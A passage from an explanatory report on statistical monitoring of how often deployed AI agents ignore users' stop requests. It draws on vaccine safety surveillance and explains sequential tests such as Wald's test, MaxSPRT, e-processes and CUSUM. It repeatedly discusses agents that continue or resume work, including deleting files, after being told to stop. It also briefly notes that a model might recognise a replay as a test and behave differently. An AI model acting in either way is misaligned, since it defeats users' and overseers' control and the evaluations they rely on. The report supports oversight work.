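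| Week of 11 February 2007 | First signal: 59 seizures in the 42 days after vaccination, against 38 expected, from 25,779 doses |
| July 2007 | Distribution stops because of unrelated manufacturing problems |
| 27 February 2008 | The committee drops its preference for MMRV |
| June 2009 | The committee accepts either option for a young child's first dose and asks doctors to discuss the risks with parents |
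| May 2010 | CDC advises separate injections for that dose unless the parent prefers MMRV |

Nicola Klein and colleagues published the full study in 2010 as *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*. They had chosen six outcomes to monitor, including seizures, allergic reactions and arthritis. They based the expected number of seizures on children who had received the MMR vaccine, with or without the varicella vaccine, between 2000 and 2006.

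After the signal appeared, the researchers looked at when the seizures happened. With every measles-containing vaccine, seizures clustered about 7 to 10 days after the injection, when fevers also peaked. There was no such cluster after varicella vaccine given alone. A coding error or a general rise in seizures was therefore a poor explanation, since neither would concentrate seizures in those four days.

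They also checked the diagnosis codes against patients' charts. Medical record analysts, who didn't know which vaccine each child had received, read all the charts they could obtain for seizures after MMRV. For the separate injections, they read the charts for seizures on days 7 to 10 and a random sample of the rest. This is similar to having people read every monitor flag in the most important group and a sample of the rest. In the 451 usable charts, the analysts confirmed an acute seizure in 94% and a febrile seizure in 87%. To allow for the unread charts, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different plausible confirmation rates, and the result barely changed.

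The final comparison covered 83,107 children who received MMRV and 376,354 who received both injections on the same day. The risk of a seizure on days 7 to 10 was 1.98 times as high after MMRV (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). The extra risk is the relative risk minus one, multiplied by the rate in the comparison group. For MMRV, this was 4.3 extra febrile seizures per 10,000 doses, or one per 2,300. For the invented service's update, it would be (2 − 1) × 0.5%, or one extra failure per 200 stop requests.

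Most of the comparison group came from earlier years, which Klein and colleagues recognised as a limitation. So they also compared each child's risk on days 7 to 10 with the same child's risk later, and again found that the risk on days 7 to 10 was nearly double. I find this analysis especially convincing because stable differences between the two groups of children can't explain the result.

Early results from a separate study by Merck, the manufacturer, show why the choice of period matters. Pediatric News reported seven febrile seizures on days 5 to 12 after MMRV and three after separate injections, with 14,263 children in each group. Over the full 30 days, the counts were 14 and 19, so MMRV looked safer. Seizures with other causes had obscured the few extra ones in the second week. Similarly, if an update made agents more likely to ignore a stop request at first but less likely to resume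 the work hours later, a combined count could hide the initial increase. A developer should count those two failures separately as well as together.

The advisory committee considered how severe each side effect was as well as how often it occurred. MMRV stayed on the market although it caused about four extra febrile seizures per 10,000 children, while RotaShield left the market after causing about one extra case of intussusception per 10,000 infants. Untreated intussusception can kill an infant, whereas a febrile seizure is frightening but usually harmless. Similarly, one agent that keeps deleting files after a stop request could matter more than ten that keep formatting a spreadsheet.

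People can disagree about what to do even when a risk is well established. CIDRAP's *New CDC advisers scale back recommendations on MMRV vaccine in young kids* reports that in September 2025 the committee's new members voted 8 to 3, with one abstention, to stop recommending MMRV before age four. CDC's briefing that month gave essentially the same estimate of the extra risk as in 2010. CDC adopted the new advice in October, but CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reported in March that a court ruling had effectively nullified the vote.

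### Signals that fade

In 2005, VAERS received an increasing number of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after vaccination with Menactra, a new meningitis vaccine. As Gandhi and colleagues describe, rapid cycle analysis in the Datalink found no association, and vaccination continued. The syndrome is so rare that the analysis couldn't rule out a very small increase in risk, but the reports alone would have been much more worrying.

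Active surveillance also produces false alarms, which can be hard to identify. Early monitoring of Shingrix, a shingles vaccine, suggested a fivefold risk of the same syndrome, but the increase didn't persist as more data arrived. However, the FDA later added a warning about the syndrome to the Shingrix label, so I wouldn't call the alarm simply false. One possible reason for a false alarm is that the first people to receive a vaccine tend to be at higher risk of illness than later recipients. The first users of a new model version could be unusual too, perhaps because they give agents harder work and interrupt them more often.

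Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) reviewed the Datalink's experience and concluded that some causes of false signals were preventable, while others would affect any such system. They considered chart review essential for investigating a signal.

### How the comparison applies to stop requests

The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Vaccine monitoring | Monitoring stop requests |
|---|---|
| Dose | Stop request that reached the model |
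| Adverse event | Non-compliance |
| Diagnosis code | Monitor flag |
| Chart review | A person reading the log |
| New vaccine | New model version |
| Older vaccine | Previous version |
| Voluntary report | User complaint |

A stop request is more like a vaccine dose than a drug taken for years. Gandhi and colleagues say rapid cycle analysis suits vaccines because exposure is brief, the monitored outcomes usually follow soon after, and large numbers of people receive a new vaccine quickly. All three are true of stop requests at a large service. The invented service handles as many stop requests in 13 days as the Datalink had recorded MMRV doses when the first signal appeared.

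A stop request is still only loosely comparable to a dose. A dose may cause a seizure, but a stop request only gives the agent an opportunity to fail, and the cause of the failure is in the model or the software around it. Children also have seizures without any vaccine, so researchers have to estimate how many would have happened anyway. An agent can't ignore a stop request unless someone sends one, so nobody needs to ask whether a confirmed failure was a coincidence, though they still need the old version's failure rate to know whether the update made failures more common.

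Diagnosis codes and monitor flags both need checking. In the MMRV study, chart review confirmed 87% of the coded cases as febrile seizures, whereas only 29% of the invented monitor's flags are real failures. Klein and colleagues attributed their high figure to counting only emergency and hospital visits. A developer could similarly count only cases where the agent repeats the exact kind of action the user told it to stop. This would miss some failures, but if it missed the same share under both versions and produced few false flags, a doubling of the true rate would still look like a doubling.

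### Where the comparison fails

Vaccines stay the same for years, while developers may replace model versions within weeks. The change in advice on MMRV came a year after the first signal, and CDC's final guidance came two years after that. An agent developer who took that long would be studying a version that nobody used any more. The developer could combine evidence from several versions, but only by assuming that they fail in similar ways.

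A developer may also switch every user to the new version at once, which leaves only earlier data for comparison. The MMRV study had a comparison group from the same period, because many children still received separate injections. But parents and doctors chose which vaccine each child received, so the groups could have differed in other ways. A developer can avoid both problems by randomly keeping some users on the old version, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

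Logs arrive much faster than health records. Some Datalink studies wait 12 weeks so that the records are at least 90% complete. A developer can have most of its data within seconds and needs to wait only to see whether the agent resumes the work. The faster data help only if someone labels them.

A developer can withdraw a model version within minutes, but nobody can take back a vaccine dose a child has already received. Withdrawing a vaccine too early can also do great harm. RotaShield's withdrawal delayed efforts to reduce rotavirus disease worldwide, according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*. Restoring an old model usually does less harm, so a developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence, although a rollback can't recover every file that an agent deleted after its user said "stop".

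Perhaps the largest difference is that one defect can affect every copy of a model. Children differ biologically, and even a harmful vaccine injures very few of them. Copies of a model have the same weights, so if one ignores a stop request worded a certain way, the others may often ignore it too, and failures will cluster. Klein and colleagues checked for a comparable problem at their largest site and found that the raised risk wasn't limited to particular batches of vaccine. A developer can similarly check whether failures come from one harness version or one plug-in.

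Identical copies also make the cause of a failure easier to find. A developer can replay the conversation that led to it a hundred times on each version, with the tools disconnected, and count how often the failure recurs. Vaccine researchers can't do the same, because a child can receive a first dose only once. However, a model might detect that the replay is a test and behave differently, which a vaccine can't do.

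### Proposals to monitor AI in this way

Several proposals for monitoring AI borrow from drug and vaccine safety, though mostly for broader purposes than counting ignored stop requests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for developers and users to report incidents, and cites VAERS among its medical examples. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting individuals' reports about deployed AI, and also draws on research about VAERS. Such systems could reveal kinds of failure that no developer thought to look for. But like VAERS, they would lack a denominator, here the total number of stop requests, so they couldn't show whether 50 reports of agents ignoring "stop" meant a rate of 0.5% or 0.005%.

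*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adapts drug safety monitoring to continuous monitoring of AI in use, with separate baselines for different groups of users. It covers harms that build up slowly, such as dependency and loss of skills. Rapid cycle analysis is less suited to these harms for the same reason it is less suited to side effects that take years to appear. The paper's proposal to escalate cases by severity rather than raw counts applies more directly to stop requests, because a count gives every ignored request equal weight.

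*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring after release. It supports such monitoring but leaves out language models, because monitoring remains an unsolved problem even for simpler systems that predict diagnoses or risks. One obstacle is the shortage of reliable labels, which also makes ignored stop requests harder to count.

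*Beyond Training* (2026) calls drug surveillance the right model for monitoring what deployed AI systems can do. It favours reporting run by a regulator because the company running a system may be the adversary. Even an honest developer has an incentive to count disputed clean-ups as compliance when a release depends on the result. The Datalink avoids much of this problem because CDC and health care organisations do the counting, not the vaccine's manufacturer. An agent developer could reduce the problem by letting an outside auditor choose which logs people read.

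## How can the rate be checked every day without a flood of false alarms?

Vaccine researchers check their counts every week, and a developer worried about a bad update will want to check every day. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, so the developer needs a test that accounts for the checks already made. In the examples below, human reviewers have confirmed every failure counted for the invented service.

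### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the developer runs it once. An alarm that goes off on any day with 16 or more failures has about the same false alarm rate on a single day, but over 30 days with no change in the agents, it would go off at least once about 78% of the time.

Testing the running total instead of each day's count reduces false alarms, because successive totals share most of their data, but false alarms still accumulate. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how the chance of a false alarm grows when someone repeats a 5% test after every new pair of patients, one on each of two treatments. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reproduces their figures.

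| Pairs tested so far | False alarms, continuous measurements | False alarms, either-or outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The last column starts low because a few either-or results can't reach significance. Even if the first five pairs all favour the same treatment, the result isn't significant, because that happens by chance one time in 16. Daily totals at a large service behave more like the continuous measurements, since each look adds about ten failures. If the looks continue forever, a false alarm becomes certain.

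A developer who knows in advance how many times the rate will be checked can limit false alarms by using a stricter significance level at each check. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives McPherson's example, in which ten checks at the 5% level carry a nearly 20% chance of at least one false alarm, and using the 1.07% level instead brings that chance back to 5%. A service that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of checks, so it needs a different approach.

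### Wald's test of 0.5% against 1%

Abraham Wald designed the sequential probability ratio test for data that accumulate over time. It measures how much more probable the data are under one rate than under another. For the invented service, the two rates are the baseline of 0.5% and the feared 1%.

Every stop request changes the ratio. A failure is twice as probable at 1% as at 0.5%, so it multiplies the ratio by 2. A compliant response is slightly less probable (99% against 99.5%), so it multiplies the ratio by about 0.995. After x failures in n requests,

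likelihood ratio = 2ˣ × (0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ⁻ˣ

When failures are rare, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer with less arithmetic. If the developer expects μ failures, the probability of seeing exactly C is e^(−μ) × μ^C / C!. Putting 2μ in place of μ and dividing the second expression by the first leaves 2^C × e^(−μ). In natural logarithms,

log ratio = C × ln 2 − μ

Here C is the total number of failures so far, and μ is the number expected at the baseline rate of 10 a day. Suppose the service records 14, 17, 19 and 21 failures on four successive days after an update.

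| Day | Failures | Total | Expected total | Log ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 10 | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 17 | 31 | 20 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 19 | 50 | 30 | 4.7 | 105 |
| 4 | 21 | 71 | 40 | 9.2 | 10,000 |

The developer continues until the ratio reaches one of two boundaries. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the upper boundary is 1/0.05, or 20. For a 5% chance of missing a doubling, the lower boundary is 1/20. (Wald's formulas give 19 and 1/19, but with those boundaries the 5% limits hold only approximately.) On the log scale, the boundaries are 3.0 and −3.0, and the invented counts pass the upper one on day three. A developer who wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm would set the upper boundary at 1,000, or 6.9 on the log scale, which the counts pass on day four.

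Crossing the upper boundary justifies rejecting the 0.5% rate, with a known limit on how often that would be a mistake. The chance that the rate has doubled also depends on how likely a doubling was beforehand, so crossing the boundary doesn't mean that chance is 95%. If one update in 50 doubles the rate and the rest leave it unchanged, a doubling is only about 29% likely at a ratio of 20, 68% likely at day three's ratio of 105, and more than 99% likely at day four's ratio.

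Crossing the lower boundary is evidence that the rate has not doubled, but it may still have risen by a smaller amount. The log ratio falls on average whenever the true rate is below about 0.72%. If the update had raised the rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the developer would still accept 0.5% about 85% of the time. While the ratio is between the boundaries, the developer can only collect more data.

### A test without a single alternative

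A developer seldom knows how large a rise to expect. Kulldorff and colleagues addressed this in 2011 with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. At each look, it compares the baseline with whichever higher rate fits the data best. With C failures against μ expected, the best-fitting rate is C/μ times the baseline, and the log ratio becomes

log ratio = μ − C + C × ln(C/μ)

If C is no larger than μ, the log ratio is zero, because the test detects only a rise. For the invented counts, the log ratio is 0.7, 2.6, 5.5 and 9.7 on the four days. By day four the best-fitting rate is about 0.9%, which is 1.8 times the baseline (71/40).

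Choosing the alternative after seeing the data makes the ratio larger, so the boundary has to be higher. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, list exact critical values for a 5% false alarm limit. These depend on the length of monitoring, measured by the number of failures expected at the baseline rate.

| Expected failures by the end | Days at the invented service | Critical value |
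|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.47 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.95 |
| 300 | 30 | 4.14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.32 |

Whether 30 or 100 days of monitoring are planned, the counts pass the critical value on day three, as they do in Wald's test. A single ordinary test would need a log ratio of only about 1.35, so a developer who didn't correct for checking every day would have raised the alarm on day two.

These critical values allow a signal at any moment, even after a single failure. If the service's first stop request failed, the log ratio would be 4.3 and the 30-day test would signal at once. Kulldorff and Silva therefore suggest waiting for at least three to six events before signaling. This minimum lowers the critical value, so it can also speed up detection of real rises. In a test capped at 20 expected events, requiring six events raises the chance of catching a doubled risk from 92% to 95% and slightly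 shortens the average wait. The minimum hardly matters for a service with ten failures a day, but it would help with a small product that gets only a few stop requests a day.

The developer has to choose the cap before starting, and monitoring with a low cap can miss a moderate rise. If the true rate is 1.5 times the baseline, monitoring capped at 20 expected failures detects the rise 45% of the time. A cap of 50 raises that to 80%, and a cap of 100 to 98%. The invented service would reach those caps in two, five and ten days. Reaching a low cap without a signal is therefore only weak evidence that there was no small rise.

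Checking once a day instead of after every failure makes these critical values stricter than necessary. Slides from the Sentinel Initiative's *ICPE 2018 Sequential and SequentialDesign Workshop* (2018) call the unused part of the false alarm limit "alpha wasting" and describe hybrid methods that avoid it. Of the 18 vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, 61% used some version of the maximised test, and weekly checks were most common.

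### Two versions side by side

The tests so far compare the new version with a baseline rate from the past. If the developer randomly gives half its users the old version, it can compare the two directly. Suppose each version receives the same number of stop requests. If they are equally good at stopping, each failure is equally likely to come from either, like the toss of a coin. With C failures from the new version out of N from both, the maximised test's log ratio is

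log ratio = C × ln(2C/N) + (N − C) × ln(2(N − C)/N)

whenever more than half the failures come from the new version, and zero otherwise. If the new version handles a share p of the requests instead of half, C/(pN) replaces 2C/N, and (N − C)/((1 − p)N) replaces the other fraction.

If the invented service splits its traffic in half, it needs two days to collect 2,000 stop requests for each version. Suppose the new version's counts over four such periods are again 14, 17, 19 and 21, and the old version's are 9, 11, 10 and 10. The log ratios are 0.5, 1.2, 2.5 and 4.4. By the third period, they are less than half what they were against a fixed baseline of 10, because the test now has to allow for chance variation in the old version's failures too.

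R Project's *CV.Binomial* documents a function that calculates the critical value, given a cap on the total number of failures from both versions. Wald's test is easier to do by hand. If the new version fails twice as often, two-thirds of the failures should come from it, so each of its failures multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4/3 and each of the old version's multiplies it by 2/3. The log ratio reaches 2.2 after six days and 4.2 after eight, passing the boundary of 3.0 in the last period.

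### Tests as bets

Another way to understand Wald's ratio is as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the baseline. The gambler starts with £1. Each failure doubles the money, and each compliant response costs about 0.5% of it. At a true rate of 0.5% the game is fair, since the gains and losses balance on average:

0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × 0.99497 = 1

With the invented counts, the gambler has 74p after the first day, £4.40 after the second, £105 after the third and about £10,000 after the fourth. Winning that much from a fair game would take a lot of luck, so the better explanation is that the game isn't fair, which means the failure rate is above 0.5%.

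Under Ville's inequality, published in 1939, a gambler who plays a fair game and can never go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. If the chance were higher, gamblers could stop as soon as they had £20 and would leave with more than £1 on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. The limit covers all moments of the game combined, so the developer can check the rate as often as it likes and stop or continue for any reason.

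*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this idea, the e-process, which is a running measure of evidence that never goes below zero and never exceeds the winnings in some such fair game. Raising an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α. Wald's ratio is one e-process, and if the alternative hypothesis is exactly right, it grows faster on average, on the log scale, than any other.

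A developer that doesn't know the size of the rise can divide the £1 among several bets, for example by putting 25p on each of 0.6%, 0.75%, 1% and 1.5%. The total is £1.11 after day one, £5.70 after day two, £81 after day three and about £4,200 after day four, so it passes £20 on day three. The developer always has at least a quarter of what it would have had by putting the whole pound on the best of the four bets. Unlike the maximised test, this method needs no cap on how long monitoring lasts. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) takes a related approach to side-by-side comparisons, averaging over all the alternatives instead of choosing one.

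The same reasoning gives a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each look at the data. With 95% probability, all of them contain the true rate. The developer bets against every possible rate, and each interval contains the rates against which the bet hasn't yet reached £20. For the intervals below, the developer spreads the stake over all rates, with less on higher rates and an average rate of 0.5%. A different spread would change the intervals' width but not the 95% guarantee.

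| Day | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% to 1.17% | 0.28% to 1.42% |
| 2 | 0.53% to 1.10% | 0.42% to 1.30% |
| 3 | 0.62% to 1.10% | 0.51% to 1.27% |
| 4 | 0.69% to 1.12% | 0.58% to 1.28% |

The ordinary interval excludes 0.5% on day two, a day before the confidence sequence does, but it is reliable only if a single check was planned in advance. The confidence sequence also shows how large the rise might be. On day four, the rate could have risen by as little as about a sixth or by more than 150%, and a small rise would call for a different response than a large one.

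### Planning a fixed number of looks

Group-sequential designs suit clinical trials, which usually have a target number of patients and a committee that meets a few times during the trial. *Interim analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes the two best-known designs. Both use a standardised score, which measures how far the result is from no difference in units of its usual chance variation. A single two-sided 5% test requires a score of 1.96.

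| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Exact Poisson probabilities give scores of about 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 for the invented counts, so both designs signal on day three of a plan with five daily looks. The usual shortcut, which divides the excess by the square root of the expected count, exaggerates how surprising a high count is when the numbers are small. It gives 2.46 on day two, which would wrongly cross Pocock's boundary. These boundaries also reserve half of the 5% for a fall in the rate. If the developer put all of it on a rise, Pocock's boundary would be about 2.1, and the day-two score of 2.2 would just cross it. Planning only five looks can therefore give an earlier signal than the tests that allow unlimited looks.

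Scheduled looks seldom happen exactly as planned, though. In a trial of the heart drug propranolol with 3,837 patients, the monitoring committee had scheduled seven looks with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries and stopped the trial at the sixth, almost a year early. The method assumed equal numbers of deaths between looks, and critics pointed out that the committee's meetings hadn't been spaced that way. That experience led Lan and DeMets to develop alpha spending, in which researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% false-alarm risk they may use by the time they have a given share of the data. After a fifth of the data, a Pocock-type plan has used about 1.5 of the 5 percentage points, and an O'Brien-Fleming-type plan only about 0.001.

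Alpha spending lets the developer choose when to check the data as it goes, but the developer still has to fix, or at least estimate, the total amount of data. Checking more often once the score nears the boundary usually has little effect on false alarms, but DeMets and Lan cite a calculation showing that someone who tried hard to abuse the method could double them. For an update that might be harming users, a Pocock-type plan seems better than an O'Brien-Fleming plan because it leaves a realistic chance of an early alarm. Trials often prefer O'Brien-Fleming partly because their first patients may not represent the later ones, which can also be true of a version's first users.

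### What each test costs and assumes

The table shows roughly how many stop requests each test needs when the rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%. The first two rows allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the doubling. The next two also limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and would almost never miss a doubling if left to run. All rows except the first and last assume a check after every request.

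| Test | Requests needed if the rate doubles | If the rate hasn't changed | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary test | 3,300 | 3,300 | The single look |
| Wald's test | 1,600 on average | 1,800 on average | The alternative rate |
| Maximised test, 20-day cap | 1,900 on average | Runs to the cap of 40,000 | The cap |
| Four bets | At most about 2,400 on average | No set end | How to divide the stake |
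| O'Brien-Fleming, five looks | At most slightly more than 3,300 | Slightly more than 3,300 | The total, and the looks or spending plan |

Wald's test needs about half as much data as the ordinary test, as long as the raised rate it assumes is close to the true one. The maximised test needs slightly more data than Wald's and works for a rise of any size. It runs for a long time when the rate hasn't changed, which would be a serious drawback in a trial, where every patient has to be recruited. Kulldorff and Silva consider this the least important criterion in safety monitoring, because the records keep arriving anyway. A developer's records also keep arriving, but it has to pay people to label them.

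All five tests assume that failures are independent, and clustered failures can badly break the guarantee. If one user sends five stop requests and the agent ignores them all, Wald's ratio rises 32-fold, enough to pass the boundary of 20 on its own. The developer can count failed episodes instead of failed requests or, more roughly, divide the log ratio by the design effect. With the design effect of 3.6 calculated earlier for the invented service, the log ratio on day four falls from 9.2 to 2.6, and the test would not yet have signaled.

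The tests also look for a rise that begins when monitoring begins; a change at an unknown later date calls for a different method.

### Sequential tests inside a single run

E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, applies the betting idea to one agent's run at a time. A verifier, often another language model, scores the run after each step. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, so a false alarm means flagging a run that would have succeeded. E-valuator flags a run once its scores so far look much more like those of failing runs than those of successful ones.

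It needs a calibration set of past runs that people or an answer key have marked as successes or failures. It uses one part of the set to fit a simple statistical model for each step, which estimates the likelihood ratio between failure and success. In the other part, it records the highest ratio that each successful run reached, then sets the alarm threshold so that few successful runs would cross it, allowing for the limited size of the calibration set. Ville's threshold of 1/α would need no calibration data, but its guarantee applies only if the ratios are exact, and these are estimates.

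Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on six sets of maths and general questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. They calibrated on a fifth of the data, and false alarms stayed within the chosen limit on all six sets. The table gives results at a false alarm limit of 40% for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
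|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier scores | 84% | 60% |
| A version of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Calibrated threshold on raw scores | 36% | 12% |

Stopping runs early when they seemed likely to fail also saved computation. The saving was modest on one maths set, where the agent generated 84% as much text and kept 86% of its original accuracy.

A developer could use the same design to watch each action an agent takes after a stop request and to trigger a forced stop when the actions look like those of past failures. But the false alarm limit applies to each response, so even a 5% limit would mean about 100 false flags a day at the invented service. A much lower limit needs far more calibration data. With the split of the error limit that Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 1% limit requires at least 765 compliant responses just to set the threshold, and a 0.1% limit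 requires more than 10,000. The guarantee also covers only runs like those in the calibration set, and an update to the agent may make its runs different. E-valuator would therefore work better as a monitor, and the developer would still have to feed its confirmed flags into one of the tests for a rise in the overall rate.

### Many tests at once

An update might harm only one group of users, such as those who write in Korean, so the developer may want a separate test for each group. Five products, ten languages and four types of request make 200 groups. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer should expect about ten false alarms from an update that changed nothing, even if every test is sequential.

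The simplest correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each gets 0.025% and its e-process has to reach 4,000 instead of 20. If the invented daily counts came from one such group, the signal would come on day four instead of day three. But an average group gets only ten stop requests a day and one failure every 20 days. A doubling in that group alone would take more than a year to detect, and no correction can make up for the lack of data. The developer would do better to test a few large groups that it has a reason to worry about, and to have people read the failures in the rest.

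A less strict goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. One rule for e-processes ranks the groups by the strength of their evidence. With a 5% limit and 200 groups, a single group must still reach 4,000 to raise an alarm on its own, but if ten groups have all reached 400, the developer can raise the alarm for all ten. The rule allows the groups' results to depend on one another, which matters here because all the groups share one model. However, false alarms are likely to arrive together, and because the 5% limit applies to an average, many of the alarms on an occasional day may be false.

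*Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024) also combines sequential testing with a limit on false discoveries, and is presented as the first proposal to do both for databases of drug side effects. Its simulations monitor reports of amnesia for many drugs at once. Some of the drugs it flagged have been linked to amnesia in the medical literature, which is reassuring, but the paper draws no medical conclusions.

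The most important question is usually whether the overall rate has risen, so the developer can reserve most of the allowed false-alarm probability for that test. It might give 4 of the 5 percentage points to the overall rate, which raises the boundary only from 20 to 25, and divide the remaining point among the groups. With the invented counts, the overall test would still signal on day three.

### When the baseline is only an estimate

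The Poisson form of the maximised test treats the baseline as "known with certainty", in the words of *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022), but the developer of the invented service can only estimate it. Even after a month of counts, the interval for the baseline is 0.44% to 0.56%. If the true baseline is 0.56% and the developer tests against 0.5%, the chance of a false alarm in 30 days is more than 20% instead of 5%. That chance approaches 100% as monitoring continues, because the test is correctly detecting that the true rate differs from the wrong baseline.

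A cautious developer could test against the upper end of the interval. With 11.2 failures expected a day instead of 10, the log ratio for the invented data is only 3.5 on day three, below the critical value of 4.14, but reaches 6.5 on day four, so the alarm comes a day later. Among the methods in use, Gandhi and colleagues also list a conditional version of the maximised test that treats the earlier count as subject to chance too.

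None of these methods helps if the baseline drifts for reasons unrelated to the update. Davis recalls that when the Vaccine Safety Datalink team tested its methods on past data, an older whooping cough vaccine looked less likely to cause seizures than its gentler replacement, the opposite of what trials had suggested. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, most likely because data collection had improved. Improving a monitor could similarly change the failure rate a developer records, even if the agents behave as before. Comparing two versions side by side avoids this problem, and is probably worth the extra data it requires if the service is large enough to split its traffic.

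The developer can also test the whole procedure by randomly splitting users of the old version into two halves and running it on them. The halves have no real difference in failure rate, so if more than about 5% of these trial runs end in an alarm, something is wrong with the counts or the assumptions.

Labels that change later can also cause false alarms. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* examines sequential tests in which some events turn out not to be real. Adding events that an earlier check missed doesn't increase false alarms, but counting events that are later removed does, because the test has in effect used a lower boundary. If reviewers decided that eight of the 50 failures by day three were acceptable clean-ups, the maximised log ratio would fall from 5.5 to 2.1 and the signal would disappear. The developer should therefore count a failure only once a person has confirmed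 it, and add late discoveries as they come in.

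## How soon would a rise after a model update or fine-tuning be noticed?

The detection delay depends mainly on how many stop requests the changed agent receives and how large the rise is, but also on whether the developer knows when the change happened. An update has a release date, but many other changes are unannounced. An engineer may reword the harness's instructions, a customer may fine-tune the model (train it further on the customer's own examples), or users may start giving agents longer jobs. A supplier can also change a model without changing its name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

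### When the developer knows the date

For an update, the developer can start a fresh sequential test at release and use earlier data only to set the baseline. In Wald's test, each failure adds 0.693 to the log ratio and each compliant response subtracts 0.005. If the true rate is 1%, the average change per stop request is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.005) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.995) = 0.00194

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how fast data from one distribution build up evidence against another. At 2,000 requests a day, the log ratio rises by about 3.9 a day on average.

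If the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the doubling, Wald's boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25. If the rate has doubled, the log ratio ends at the upper boundary 90% of the time, so its average final value is about 2.38. Dividing that by 0.00194 gives about 1,220 stop requests, which the invented service receives in 15 hours. The earlier average of 1,600 for Wald's test is higher because that test missed only 5% of doublings, and because that average allowed for the last failure carrying the ratio past the boundary, which this simpler formula ignores.

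### When nobody knows the date

The developer can't leave Wald's test running to catch an unannounced change. While the rate stays at 0.5%, the log ratio falls by about 3.1 a day. After 100 days at that rate, it would be about −307, and if the rate then doubled, the log ratio would take another 80 days just to return to zero.

The CUSUM procedure, short for cumulative sum, fixes this by discarding evidence that nothing has changed. It works as follows.

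1. Start the score at zero.
2. Add 0.693 for each failure and subtract 0.005 for each compliant response.
3. Whenever the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

In this invented example, an unannounced harness change doubles the failure rate from day six. Once a day, the developer subtracts 10 from the score and adds 0.693 for each failure that day.

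| Day | Failures | Day's change | CUSUM score | Log ratio with no resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.8 | 0 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 12 | −1.7 | 0 | −5.4 |
| 3 | 16 | +1.1 | 1.1 | −4.4 |
| 4 | 8 | −4.5 | 0 | −8.8 |
| 5 | 10 | −3.1 | 0 | −11.9 |
| 6 | 18 | +2.5 | 2.5 | −9.4 |
| 7 | 23 | +5.9 | 8.4 | −3.5 |
| 8 | 19 | +3.2 | 11.6 | −0.3 |
| 9 | 21 | +4.6 | 16.1 | 4.3 |

Because the resets keep CUSUM ready to detect a change at any time, it will eventually raise a false alarm. The developer therefore can't keep the chance of one below 5%, and instead sets the average number of stop requests between false alarms, which statisticians call the average run length. An average run length of one million requests would mean a false alarm about every 500 days at the invented service. A threshold of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, keeps false alarms at least that rare. In the example, the score passes this threshold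 on day nine, the fourth day after the change.

As Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, explain, if the old and new rates are both known, no procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. A rough formula for the delay is

delay ≈ ln(stop requests between false alarms) / Kullback-Leibler divergence

For a doubling from 0.5% to 1%, this gives 13.8 / 0.00194, or about 7,100 stop requests.

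### How long the delays are

The figures below are first-order approximations that assume a known baseline and independent cases. The release test uses the 5% and 90% limits above, and CUSUM allows one false alarm per million stop requests.

| Method and change | Stop requests needed | Full traffic (2,000 a day) | 5% of traffic (100 a day) | One customer (20 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
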